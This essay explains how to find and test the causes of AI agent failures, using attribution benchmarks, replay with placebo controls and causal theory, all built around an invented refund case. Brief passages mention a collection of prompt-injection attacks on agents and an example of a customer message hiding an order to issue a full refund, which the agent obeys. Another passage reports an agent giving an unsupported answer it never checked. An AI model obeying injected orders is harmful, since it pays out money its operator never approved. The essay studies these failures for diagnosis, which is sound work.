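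Mistakes that agents make on their own are harder to pick out by their wording than planted ones. In AFTraj, another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, the word-counting classifier and GPT-4.1 tied at 50.3% over 163 failures, but only because of how the two kinds of error happened to be mixed. On planted errors, the classifier was right 66% of the time and GPT-4.1 48%. On the agents' own failures, the classifier dropped to 20%, while GPT-4.1 and the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro both reached 55%. The comparison is rough because there were only 55 of these natural failures, and most involved a different type of task from the planted ones. For a support team, the figure of about 55% is still more informative than any score on planted errors. It means the judge names the wrong turn, or no turn, nearly half the time.

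*LongRCA Bench* (2026) sorts benchmarks by whether their errors occurred naturally or were introduced deliberately, and by what the labels identify, such as a step, an agent or a type of failure. Anyone comparing scores across benchmarks needs to check both.

### The last-step shortcut

Naagarajan and Streif also studied conversations much closer to the refund case. They used τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated airline or shop customer and success depends on the final state of a database. On three of their five sets of failed runs, always naming the last step as the point of failure was right between 67% and 96% of the time.

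| Failed runs | Best rule that reads nothing | A method that reads the run |
|---|---|---|
| Shop, Llama 8B agent | 96% (last step) | 12% |
| Airline, Llama 8B agent | 88% (last step) | 53% |
| Airline, Llama 70B agent | 67% (last step) | 31% |
| Airline, Qwen 7B agent | 15% (last step) | 32% |
| Who&When, hand-built | 12% (last step) | 17% |
| Who&When, automatic | 16% (first step) | 30% |

The high scores come from how the researchers labelled the runs. Most of these agents failed by giving up, either stopping or passing the customer to a human while the task was still possible. No action had put the goal out of reach, so these runs had no decisive step under the definition in use. The researchers instead labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at or near the end of the run.

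In a larger set of 596 failures by the Llama 8B agent, only 66, or 11%, contained an action that made the goal unreachable. The share was 36% for the airline and 2% for the shop. In those 66 failures, the action tended to come in the middle of the run, and the last-step rule did little better than guessing.

These figures largely reflect one small model that seldom completed its tasks. With GPT-4.1 as the agent on telecom tasks from a newer version of the benchmark, 87% of 199 failures contained an action that made the goal unreachable. The failures outside the 11% may still have had a decisive step in the Who&When sense. For example, if an agent hands a customer to a human for no reason, replacing the hand-off with the right tool call might well rescue the run.

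One of their smaller experiments shows how much a judge's agreement with the labels depends on the wording of the question. Mistral Small, an open model, matched the labels on 41% of the 8B agent's airline failures. When the researchers told it that the decisive step for an agent that gives up is the step where it gives up, agreement rose to 85%. On the 70B agent's failures, it rose from 5% to 31%. The judge could already read the runs reasonably well, but it had been looking for an early cause, and the labels marked the later step where the agent gave up.

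### Whether there is one decisive step

The choice of definition can change a model's score by 44 points, so it presumably affects human readers' judgments too. In two studies from 2026, people looked for the faulty steps in failed runs, and the results seem at first to contradict each other.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, separately reviewed 289 runs and marked the steps they thought caused failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one. The paper concludes that a failure often has several reasonable explanations, depending on how the reader thinks the task should have been done. For example, a reader who expects the agents to search the web first puts the failure at a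 different step from a reader who is happy for them to start by writing code. The resulting dataset is called MP-Bench, for "multi-perspective".

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, found much more agreement. They ran 200 web tasks on three multi-agent systems and collected the 536 failures in a dataset called SymFail. Three people each independently chose one node (a decision, tool call, tool result or final answer) in every failed run. All three chose the same node in 73.88% of the runs, and at least two did in 95.90%.

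One percentage is a share of marked steps, and the other is a share of runs. Suppose three people read the refund conversation. Anna marks turns 2 and 4, Ben marks turns 4, 6 and 8, and Carla marks turns 4 and 8. Four turns have at least one mark, but only turn 4 has all three, so full agreement is 25%, and half of the marked turns have a single mark. If each person then has to name just one turn and all three choose turn 4, agreement on this run is 100%, even though nobody has changed their mind about which turns to mark.

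The results also differed because the instructions did. In and colleagues told their experts to judge every step and mark every repetition of the same mistake, so an agent that makes the same useless search six times gives the experts six chances to disagree. They gave the experts no guidance on what a correct run should look like, because they wanted independent interpretations. Luan and colleagues first trained their annotators on worked examples, then told them to choose the earliest point where the error could be acted on and led to the failure. Later repetitions did not count. In the refund conversation, that instruction favours turn 2 over turns 6 and 8 before annotators have weighed the case for each.

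The runs may also have been easier. In 71% of the SymFail cases, only two or three nodes came before the chosen node, where the researchers restarted the run. When the first clear error comes that early, a rule to pick the earliest error leaves few alternatives. By comparison, the hand-built runs in MP-Bench average 33 steps.

No one in either study received both sets of instructions, so we can't tell how much each of these differences contributed to the gap. The difference in what the percentages count could alone account for much of it, but this is only a guess.

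Agreement shows that people can apply a rule consistently, but a consistent rule can still pick out the wrong step. In SymFail, a fourth person reviewed every case and wrote the final label, which covered the node and the type of failure. The first three people had agreed on the whole label in 210 cases, and the fourth changed 23 of those labels.

Disagreement among experts is equally weak evidence that a failure has several causes. When only one expert marks a step, that expert may have a different but sensible view of the task, or may be tired after reading many logs. In and colleagues treat the marks as legitimate perspectives, but they did not rerun the tasks with the suggested corrections, so they can't tell these cases apart.

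### The most useful place to repair

The best argument for looking for one decisive step is the practical one that a team has to start somewhere, even if several steps contributed. The earliest step whose correction makes the run succeed seems a good place. In the refund case, correcting turn 2 prevents both the false promise and the overpayment, while correcting only turn 8 prevents the overpayment but still leaves a customer who was promised $200 and received $20.

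Some evidence suggests that location matters. Zhang et al. fed their tracer's findings back to existing multi-agent systems and report performance gains of 4.8% to 14.2%. Luan and colleagues repaired 20% of failures by intervening at a node with visible symptoms, compared with 4% at a random node, but only the interventions at symptomatic nodes included advice tailored to the symptom. Useful feedback contains more than a step number, so neither result shows that finding the single right step produced the gain.

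Both results also concern a correction to the agent's work on a task, whereas the shop's reviewer is reading a conversation that ended yesterday and wants to prevent the next overpayment. The possible repairs, such as a limit on refunds, aren't tied to any one turn. The limit would take effect at turn 8, but it would also stop overpayments that began with a different mistake at turn 2. The decisive step is a good place to start asking questions, or to intervene if something is monitoring the conversation live, but it is a much less reliable guide to what the shop should change.

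### Reading with more than one pair of eyes

Before looking for the faulty turn, the reviewer should confirm from the records that the run failed. For a refund, checking the ledger takes seconds. Models are bad at judging from a transcript whether a run failed. When Naagarajan and Streif gave 660 τ-bench conversations to Mistral Small, it classified 99% of them as failures, including successful ones.

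Several readers, some or all of whom can be models, should then go through the run separately, with access to everything the agent received, including the system prompt and the tool results. The experts in MP-Bench needed about 14 minutes for a run of eight steps and 31 minutes for a long one, so three people would need roughly 40 minutes in total for the refund run. That effort makes sense mainly for a failure that keeps coming back.

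Combining readings by different models works better than combining repeated readings by one model. In and colleagues combined the marks from several readings into a ranking and scored it from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the experts' ranking. On the hand-built runs, three readings by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best single model, scored 0.44, while one reading each by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.50. A random ranking scored 0.13. Repeated readings by one model disagreed less than readings by different models, which suggests that a single model tends to miss the same things each time. Going from three readings to ten also improved most models' scores slightly.

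In and colleagues take these results as proof that earlier benchmarks underrated models because they accepted only one right answer. They are partly right, but a ranking is also an easier test, since a judge gets credit for finding any of several marked steps.

Each reader should write down why a turn is a suspect and what the agent should have done instead. With the marks that Anna, Ben and Carla made, the list for the refund would look like this:

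| Turn | Marked by | Reason | What the agent should have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 of 3 | It applied a withdrawn policy | Check that the policy is in force |
| 8 | 2 of 3 | It paid $200 without checking the amount | Compare the amount with the order and the current policy |
| 2 | 1 of 3 | It confirmed nine days without opening the order | Open the order first |
| 6 | 1 of 3 | It promised a sum it had not checked | Promise only what the current policy allows |

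Turn 4, where the shop's reviewer looked, ranks first with three marks. Turn 2, the decisive step under the Who&When definition, has only one. Investigating the turns in this order is sensible, but a team that kept only the top entry would again have a single-cause diagnosis.

SymFail gives a reason to take marks made by only one annotator seriously. In 214 cases, only two of the first three annotators agreed on the complete label. A fourth annotator, who had read all their reasons and the evidence, sided with the majority in 124 cases and the minority in 48, and wrote a new label in the other 42. A majority vote would therefore have produced a different label from the fourth annotator's in 90 cases.

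Written reasons are also easier to check than marks. Anna's entry for turn 2 implies that if the agent had opened the order, it would have seen four days and paid $20. Ben and Carla may doubt this because the withdrawn policy would still have been in the search results. The three can settle it by restoring the conversation to turn 2 and letting the agent open the order.

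## Testing a suspected cause by replaying the conversation

Anna, Ben and Carla can't settle their disagreement about turn 2 by rereading the transcript, because each is making a prediction about a conversation that never took place.

The transcript also cannot show that the missing instruction caused the overpayment, since the conversations that went well lacked the instruction too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading and labelling finished transcripts cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it.

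They met this problem in their own work when they used a public collection of attacks on agents to study how harmful text reached the agent in successful attacks. Responses from online services carried the text in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but also in 84.6% of all the task pairs they could classify, because the makers of the collection had put it there. The high share among successful attacks therefore doesn't show that services are the weak point. After adjustment for the type of attack, the odds of success through a service were 1.15 times those through a local file, with an uncertainty range from 0.63 to 2.02, so there may be no difference. A support team can make the same mistake if it counts how often a withdrawn policy appears only in its failed tickets.

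Comparing failed conversations with successful ones helps a little, but it is difficult to find two that differ in only one respect. A customer who exaggerates a delay, for example, may also be angrier or push harder for money. It is easier to take one conversation and change one detail.

### Recording and restoring a run

A replay restores a recorded run to a chosen point, changes one thing or nothing, and lets the agent continue from there.

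Replaying a conversation requires more than a transcript. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, could not use previously published failure logs because they contained only the agents' messages, which were not enough to restart a run. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a logger that stores the system prompt, the complete input to each model call, every tool definition and tool call, and any changes to files. It also stores the model name the program requested and the one the provider reported, since a provider may change the model behind a name. *Chronicle* (2026) adds the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses words.

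The log also needs the full result of each tool call. For the refund, that includes the text of the policy as the search returned it, because someone may have changed the archive before anyone investigates.

To restore a run, Luan and colleagues restart the agent's program from the beginning and intercept every call it makes to a model or a tool. Their software compares each call with the one in the log and returns the recorded answer if the two match, so the program repeats the old run without the model generating anything new. If a call doesn't match, the replay stops. At the chosen point, the software makes the change, and from then on the model and the tools respond live.

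A "live" replay has to use copies of the shop's order records, ledger and search index, not its real refund tool, and the shop has to reset those copies before every attempt. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a fixed list of recorded tool responses is not enough, because the agent may make different requests after the change. If the new prompt line leads the agent to search for "current refund policy", the log contains no response to that search, but a copy of the index can return one.

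The reviewer then changes one thing, such as a line in the prompt, a search result or a sentence in an earlier reply, and keeps everything else the same, including the model. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) recommends checking repairs with the deployed agent, because a fix that works on a stronger model may fail on the one customers talk to.

### Subtracting the placebo

The model's replies vary, so some replays succeed by luck. Placebo replays measure how often this happens by restoring the run to the same point, changing nothing, and letting the agent continue. If 25% of replays succeed with a change and 5% succeed without it, the change raised the success rate by 20 percentage points.

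Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, call this difference causal repair. For a replacement action a′ at step t, it is

causal repair(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

Here aₜ is the agent's original action at that step, k is the number of continuations, and Yⱼ is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails. The first term is the success rate after the change, and the second is the success rate of the placebo. Canale and Soulis use k = 5 for both.

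Their test environment resembles the refund case. The agents work in the back office of a simulated online shop. In one type of task, a customer asks for compensation for late deliveries, and the agent must distinguish the current policy from an outdated one and ignore a false claim in the customer's ticket. Canale and Soulis collected 62 failed runs where the agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts and seldom recovered when restarted. They gave each run to 13 models and asked each model to pick one step and propose one replacement action.

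In one of these runs, the fault was a missing or incomplete e-mail to the customer. Seven models rewrote the e-mail at step 43, and after each rewrite the agent succeeded in all five continuations. The placebo at that step succeeded in one of five, so each of these repairs scored +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund at step 42. None of its five continuations succeeded, while three of five did with the placebo, so it scored −60. Without the placebo, this change would have looked wrong but harmless, when it had probably made things worse. The placebo's success rate also differed between neighbouring steps, which is a good reason to start it at the same step as the repair, although with five continuations some of that difference may be noise.

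The best model, Grok 4.7, achieved an average causal repair of +51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. No difference between the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For five of the failures, no model achieved a repair in any continuation. Canale and Soulis point out that some failures combine several independent mistakes, which one action can't correct. When they replayed the agent's own action at random steps, 27.7% of continuations succeeded. Without a placebo, those successes would have been attributed to the diagnosis.

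They also tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, which solved 92% of its tasks at the first attempt. After 210 attempts, they had only three failures that recurred in fresh attempts. When they restarted those runs unchanged, the agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. If this is typical of better agents, a growing share of failures will be due to chance, and the unchanged agent would usually succeed on a rerun. Almost any prompt edit will then seem to work when a reviewer reruns the conversation only once.

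A high score shows that a change works, but not where the failure began. In an example from Canale and Soulis, an agent doesn't read the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy and correcting the amount are both valid repairs under their formula, but only the first fixes the original mistake.

### Rerunning the whole conversation

A reviewer without replay tools will usually edit the prompt and run the conversation again from the start to see whether it goes better. To measure how much such a rerun can show, Luan and colleagues reran their 536 failures of multi-agent systems on web tasks from the beginning with nothing changed. The same failure came back in 67.97% of reruns. Given up to three attempts, the unchanged systems succeeded on 6.90% of the tasks, so most of the other reruns must have failed in a new way. Asking the system to reflect on its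 failed answer gave a slightly lower success rate (4.29%), as did adding a second agent as a critic (3.73%).

Successful runs were also unstable. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 of them three times each, 39 failed at least once. All the runs used temperature 0, which is supposed to minimise randomness.

One rerun produced the correct answer without solving the problem. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but the system never got the weather records. On the rerun, it answered 30% and said it had relied on general historical patterns.

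Keeping the recorded history up to the faulty step raised the share of reproduced failures to 80.78%. The gain was about 10 percentage points when the replay reused two or three recorded nodes and about 26 points when it reused nine or more, so replay should be most useful for long runs. The single targeted intervention described earlier repaired 20.15% of the failures, nearly three times as many as three full reruns. Luan and colleagues did not subtract the result of a placebo at the same node, so the 4% for random nodes is only a rough estimate of how much luck contributed.

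### Whether the restored run behaves like the original

A restored run may differ from the original in something nobody thought to record. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment whose tools fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed script to remove the model as a source of variation. They saved the run at 24 points and restored each snapshot five times. The five copies agreed with one another at all 24 points, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time.

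The program drew its random numbers from a long fixed sequence, and the snapshots didn't record how far along it the original run had got. Every copy therefore resumed from the same wrong place, so comparing the copies with each other could not have revealed the error. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position as well, all 24 restored runs matched the original.

The final result did not change in any of these tests, because the script retried each failed call until it worked or ran out of attempts. Nobody has measured whether such differences alter what a language model does. The experiment is a reason to check a replay tool, but it doesn't show that published replay results are wrong. For a shop, the missing detail is more likely to be the date or the state of a database. *Chronicle* lists both as things that a record of inputs and outputs can miss.

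Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a two-part reporting standard. First, anyone who claims that something in an agent's history caused a failure should continue the run from a restored state with that thing removed, replaced or attributed to another source. A method that doesn't require this test for every case is acceptable if it has been validated against cases where the test was done. Second, the report should state how closely restored runs match the original with the history unedited.

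A replay can match the original conversation exactly, with an identical continuation, or statistically, with the same results about equally often. An exact match may be impossible with a model that runs on a vendor's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to one such model with the same random seed, and none of four repeats produced the same text. Teams that use these models can realistically aim for a statistical match, and they should decide beforehand how large a difference they will accept.

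### DoVer, CausalFlow and Causal Agent Replay

Several other replay methods differ mainly in what they change. DoVer, by Ma and colleagues, edits an instruction or a plan at a saved point and resumes the run three times. The edited runs succeeded in 18% to 28% of trials on web tasks and 49% on mathematics problems. These are raw rates, with no placebo rate subtracted.

DoVer's most useful idea for a reviewer is to separate refuted suspicions from inconclusive tests. If the agent carries out the edited instruction and still gets no further, the suspicion was probably wrong. If it doesn't carry out the instruction, the test shows very little. In one set of 99 trials, Ma and colleagues classed 16 suspicions as validated, 21 as refuted and 57 as inconclusive. In one inconclusive trial, the edit told an agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for that. After Ma and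 colleagues added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three previously inconclusive cases. The refund agent could likewise be unable to follow the new line in its prompt if search results carry no date or status, and a failed replay would then not show that the instruction was irrelevant.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces one step at a time, trying up to three alternatives for each. It holds a step responsible if any alternative turns the failure into a success, and it keeps the smallest edit that works. The paper reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), but the repaired run was executed only for programming tasks. For mathematics, web questions and medical browsing, a model predicted how the run would have ended, and 354 of the 555 repairs rest on such predictions. Anna would need to run the repaired conversation, because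 she is replaying it to test a prediction she already has.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool that returns to a step, has the same model make the decision again many times with nothing changed, and measures how the outcomes shift. It can also force an action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or swap the model. Redoing an early step means redoing everything after it, so a trivial early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new decision still changes the outcome by more than chance. In one example, a customer's message contains a hidden order to issue a full refund. The support agent decides to pay and calls the refund tool one step later, and the rule picks the decision, not the tool call. Shah has validated the method only on small artificial cases with known answers.

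### Replacing one reply at a time

Few of these experiments involve a user who keeps talking to the agent. The closest study of ordinary conversation builds on the well-established finding that models do worse when they receive a task in pieces. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) introduced the comparison by giving 15 models complete tasks, such as a mathematics word problem, either in one message or one detail at a time. Performance fell by an average of 39% across six types of task when the details came one at a time. The models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early, and then rely on that answer.

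Newer models still have this weakness. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 414 tasks. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% with one message to 55.4% over several turns, although some models' accuracy fell very little on programming. Two extra messages that only clarified a requirement lowered accuracy by another 4.4 percentage points. When the user suggested a change and then withdrew it, accuracy was 8.1 points lower than without the suggestion. Access to documents doesn't solve the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that every search method it tested did worse, on average, when the question came in pieces.

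The model's own earlier replies are an obvious possible cause. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), performance on the mathematics tasks partly recovered when the researchers left those replies out of the input. In some conversations, a detail the model had invented in one turn carried through several later turns to a wrong answer. The agent's "nine days" persisted in much the same way, although the customer had supplied that figure.

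In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the replies that harm performance, using five models and 627 tasks of six types. On a scale from 0 to 1, moving from one message to several turns lowered scores by between 0.137 (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 0.224 (Qwen3-14B).

The researchers then took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again. The average score rose by only 0.027, but many individual scores changed a lot, in both directions. On tasks with a clear right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. The shorter input does not seem to explain the effect. On a smaller set of conversations, they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply, and the result was almost identical.

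Wiping out all the replies doesn't show which of them mattered, so Li and colleagues developed Turn Surgery, which replaces one reply at a time. They selected 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse over several turns than with a single message. The procedure replaces the chosen reply with "Acknowledged" and leaves everything before it unchanged. It then sends the user's recorded later messages one at a time, has the model write a new reply to each, and scores the last reply. Li and colleagues did this for every reply except the last in each conversation, which gave 1,440 valid replays.

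In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), replacing a single reply improved the result. In 100 of those 151, at least two replies each improved the result when replaced alone, so a reviewer who stopped after finding one would have missed another. Human annotators often disagree about which step was at fault, and this result suggests that several of them can be right about the same conversation.

On average, though, replacing a reply left the score unchanged 57.6% of the time and lowered it 10.8% of the time. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation was almost unrelated to its effect, so a reviewer can't just look at the last few turns.

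The 63.7% combines two kinds of task. Four of the six task types have answers that are right or wrong, and for those, at least one replacement turned failure into success in 76 of 157 conversations (48.4%). The other two types receive a graded score, such as how closely a text matches a reference, and 75 of their 80 conversations improved. That share is suspiciously high, because a slight change of wording can raise a graded score, and with about six replies to try in each conversation, one of them is likely to do so. The 48.4% figure is more relevant to a refund, which is either right or wrong.

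Some of that 48.4% is probably luck as well. Li and colleagues compared each replay with the original conversation and did not run placebo replays. They worked at temperature 0, which reduces random variation but doesn't remove it. If an unchanged replay had even a 5% chance of success, six independent tries would produce at least one success in 26% of failed conversations. The true chance could be lower, but the researchers' own repeatability check shows that results vary between runs. They took the replacement with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more. In 43 of the 60 (71.7%), all three runs had the same outcome (better, worse or unchanged). Smaller effects may well be less repeatable.

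### When the user's messages no longer fit

Turn Surgery's main limit is that it keeps the user's messages fixed. This is useful because any difference must come from the model's side of the conversation, but real users respond to what the agent does. *PersonaForge* (2026) found that users pointed out errors in 38.7% of longer sessions with agents, and that 36% of those corrections came after the agent had used a tool. If the replayed agent avoids an error that the user originally pointed out, the recorded correction no longer makes sense.

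Suppose a reviewer edits turn 2 of the refund conversation so that the agent reports a four-day delay. In the recording, the customer asks for money back in the next message. A customer who read the edited turn might instead dispute the date, send a photograph of the parcel label, or apologise and leave. Replaying the recorded messages leaves out these replies, so it could make the edit look better or worse than it is.

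A second model can play the customer. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, built simulated users from 89 recorded sessions with programming agents. For each session, they listed what the user wanted, what the user would accept, and what had prompted each request. The simulated user compared the new agent's work with this list to decide what to write. They also tested an earlier simulator that could choose when to send each recorded message but could not change the messages' content or order. When the agent did something new, that simulator mostly had nothing suitable to send, and in 96% of replays it at some point just accepted the agent's work or told it to carry on. The new simulator did this in 6% of replays.

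In 52% of replays, the simulated user also asked for extra work that the real user had never requested, and in 33% it raised something too early. A judging model compared its replies with what the real users had written next and scored them 53 out of 100 for similarity. A shop could reasonably run its replays both with the recorded messages and with a simulated customer, and trust a fix more if it works in both.

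### The refund case in numbers

In the invented case, the shop restores the run to the middle of turn 4, when the search has just returned the withdrawn policy and the agent has not yet replied. It resends the customer's recorded messages, which ask how much the refund will be and then accept the offer. These happen to fit most offers the agent could make. A replay succeeds if the ledger shows $20 at the end. The shop runs 200 replays for each condition:

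| Change | Correct refunds | Success rate | Difference from placebo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (placebo) | 10 of 200 | 5% | – |
| Line added to the prompt | 50 of 200 | 25% | +20 points (13 to 27) |
| Withdrawn policy removed from the search result | 90 of 200 | 45% | +40 points (32 to 48) |
| "Nine days" corrected to four in turn 2 | 30 of 200 | 15% | +10 points (4 to 16) |

The reviewer was partly right, since adding the missing line makes a correct refund five times as likely. But three out of four customers in this position would still get the wrong amount. Removing the old policy, so that the search returns the current one, helps twice as much. Even then, the agent treats the machine as nine days late and often calculates the wrong amount.

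Ben's and Carla's explanations hold up better than Anna's here, because an agent that knows the true delay seldom arrives at $20 while the old policy is still in its context. But Anna's claim was about opening the order in turn 2, before the search. An agent that already knew about the four-day delay might have searched for something else, and only a replay from turn 2 can test that.

The differences in the table also can't simply be added up to predict what several changes would do together.

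The shop could have managed with fewer replays. A standard formula gives the number needed in each condition to tell two success rates p₁ and p₂ apart, where p̄ is their average:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. For the placebo and the prompt line, p₁ = 0.05, p₂ = 0.25 and p̄ = 0.15, so

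n = (0.990 + 0.407)² / 0.04 ≈ 48.8

About 49 replays per condition, or 98 in total, are therefore enough. About 140 per condition are needed to distinguish a 5% rate from a 15% rate, and about 90 per condition to distinguish the 25% for the prompt line from the 45% for removing the policy.

Five replays would be far too few for a single incident. If the true success rate is 25%, all five fail about 24% of the time, and the reviewer might wrongly conclude that the line was useless. Canale and Soulis could use five because they averaged over 62 failures.

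### Why a prompt edit also needs a test from the first turn

In a real conversation, a line in the system prompt is present from the customer's first message. The replays in the table added it halfway through, to a history that the agent had written without it. With the line in place from the start, the agent might open the order in turn 2, search with different words in turn 4, or start checking policies when a customer only wants to know where a parcel is. Replays that begin after the search can't show any of these changes.

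Pakhomov and Nijkamp make the same distinction in general terms. Restoring a conversation to an earlier point and editing its history measures the direct effect of what the agent reads at that point. Measuring the total effect of an event requires starting the replay before the event happened.

The replay system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) reuses a recorded reply only if the new request matches the recorded one. Every request includes the system prompt, so if that prompt is edited, the model has to answer each request again, and none of the agent's old replies can substitute for what it would write under the new prompt.

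The shop therefore needs a second set of replays that start with the customer's opening message, some with the line and some without. A simulated customer is more important here, because the conversation can change direction as early as turn 2. The shop also has to measure the placebo again, because the 5% applies only to conversations in which the agent has already repeated the nine days and found the old policy. In replays from the first turn, an unchanged agent will sometimes open the order or find the right policy, so its success rate could be well above 5%. The new line may then add less than 20 points, or more if it also prevents the mistake in turn 2.

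## Causes that act together or replace each other

The shop changed one thing at a time in its replays. The best single change, removing the withdrawn policy, still left 55% of customers with the wrong refund. The shop may not have found the real cause yet, or it may already have every cause on its list, because some failures go away only when two things are fixed at once.

Replaying a conversation with one flaw fixed tests whether the conversation would have failed without that flaw. Lawyers call this the but-for test. It works well when a failure has one cause, but it misleads when preventing the failure takes two repairs together, or when either of two repairs would be enough.

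### Two mistakes in one conversation

A customer asks an agent to send a birthday present to a friend by Friday. The agent copies the address wrongly in turn 2 and books delivery for Monday in turn 4. If a reviewer corrects only the address, the present reaches the friend on Monday, and if the reviewer corrects only the delivery, it reaches a stranger on Friday. The conversation fails either way, so neither mistake passes the but-for test, although nothing else went wrong. This failure needs a joint repair that corrects both mistakes.

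A customer has two open orders and wants to cancel one. The customer types the wrong order number, and the agent cancels that order without reading back what was in it. Either the right number or a read-back would have prevented the failure, so each mistake passes the but-for test. A reviewer who happens to test the typing error first therefore has a complete explanation and no reason to look at the missing read-back.

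If either of two faults is enough to cause a failure, the reviewer has to repair both to prevent it, but if the failure requires both faults, repairing either one is enough. In the accidents that Cook describes, every small failure is necessary, so repairing any one of them would prevent the accident.

*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) measured how often testing one repair at a time fails to find the cause. In this simulation, agents sort out problem payments, and messages between the financial systems can arrive late, twice or never. In one example, an agent closes a case because the message that the customer's payment had settled was lost. Sharma planted faults in cases that the agents otherwise handled correctly, so the cause of each failure was known. Repairing one message at a time found the cause in all 169 episodes with one harmful fault, and in all 126 episodes where two faults did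 harm only in combination. It found the cause in none of the 70 episodes where either of two faults was enough to do harm. Sharma notes that this last result follows necessarily, because repairing one fault leaves the other to cause the failure.

Faulty messages cost money in 320 episodes. In 27.8% of these, the savings from repairing each message separately did not add up to the whole loss, and in 5.6% no single repair saved anything. Single repairs still recovered 82.4% of the money, which is a reason to try them first. These rates depend on how the simulation generates faults, and Sharma's agents were fixed programs, not language models, so the rates at a support desk could be very different.

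### Halpern and Pearl's account of causes

Philosophers have long argued about cases like these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, over forty years of discussion have cast doubt on every simple version of the but-for idea, and the most popular approach now uses structural equations. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such equations to define an actual cause, the cause of one particular event.

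Structural equations list the variables in a situation and describe how each depends on the others. For the birthday present, the variables are the address, the delivery and the outcome, which is good only if the address and the delivery are both right. To test a suspected cause, one sets its variable by hand and recalculates everything that depends on it. A replay does much the same with a real agent.

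Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the simplest version of the definition. One or more facts are a cause of an outcome if they meet these conditions:

- The facts and the outcome really occurred.
- Changing the facts would have prevented the outcome, possibly while holding some other facts as they actually were.
- No smaller part of the group passes the same test.

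In the cancelled order, the typing error and the missing read-back are each a cause. In the birthday case, neither mistake is a cause by itself. The pair is the cause, and each mistake is part of it. Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions, from 2001 and 2005, also allow imagined changes to other facts. If the delivery had been fast, the address would have decided the outcome, so these definitions call each mistake a cause by itself. Halpern sees some merit in both answers. The older one is closer to ordinary speech, while the newer one distinguishes joint repairs from alternative ones. A reviewer should prefer the newer one because that distinction affects how many things the team has to fix.

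Holding other facts fixed lets us identify a cause even when a backup would have produced the same outcome. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is the cause.

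An agent can have a backup fault too. Suppose it sends a customer to the wrong department, and a timeout rule would have sent the customer there a minute later anyway. If a reviewer corrects the agent's reply and replays the conversation, the customer still ends up in the wrong department, because the timeout rule takes effect. The reviewer can conclude that correcting the reply is not enough, but can't conclude that the reply did no harm in the original conversation.

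*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) quotes an objection to the newer definition from Rosenberg and Glymour's *Review of Joseph Halpern, Actual Causality* (2018). A leader orders an obedient gang to join in a murder, and they all shoot the victim at the same moment. Any one shot would have been fatal. If the leader had not acted, nobody would have fired, so the leader's action is a cause. If one follower had refused, the victim would still have died, even with other facts held fixed, so a follower's shot is not a cause by itself. It also can't be part of a larger cause, because the leader's action is enough alone and the definition allows no superfluous members. Under this definition, the followers therefore did not cause the death, which Rosenberg and Glymour call "a morally intolerable result".

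The same thing can happen with an agent that repeats whatever customers tell it. Suppose a later reply would go wrong if "nine days" appeared in either the customer's message or the agent's confirmation. Because the agent repeats the customer's figure, that figure would be the only cause, and the agent's unchecked confirmation would not count. That result is awkward for the shop, which can change only the agent. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* prefers a definition based on whether a fact is a necessary part of some set of facts sufficient to produce the outcome. By that standard, the followers and the confirmation are causes as well. Halpern admits knowing no convincing way to argue that any one definition is right, and aims only to show that a definition is useful.

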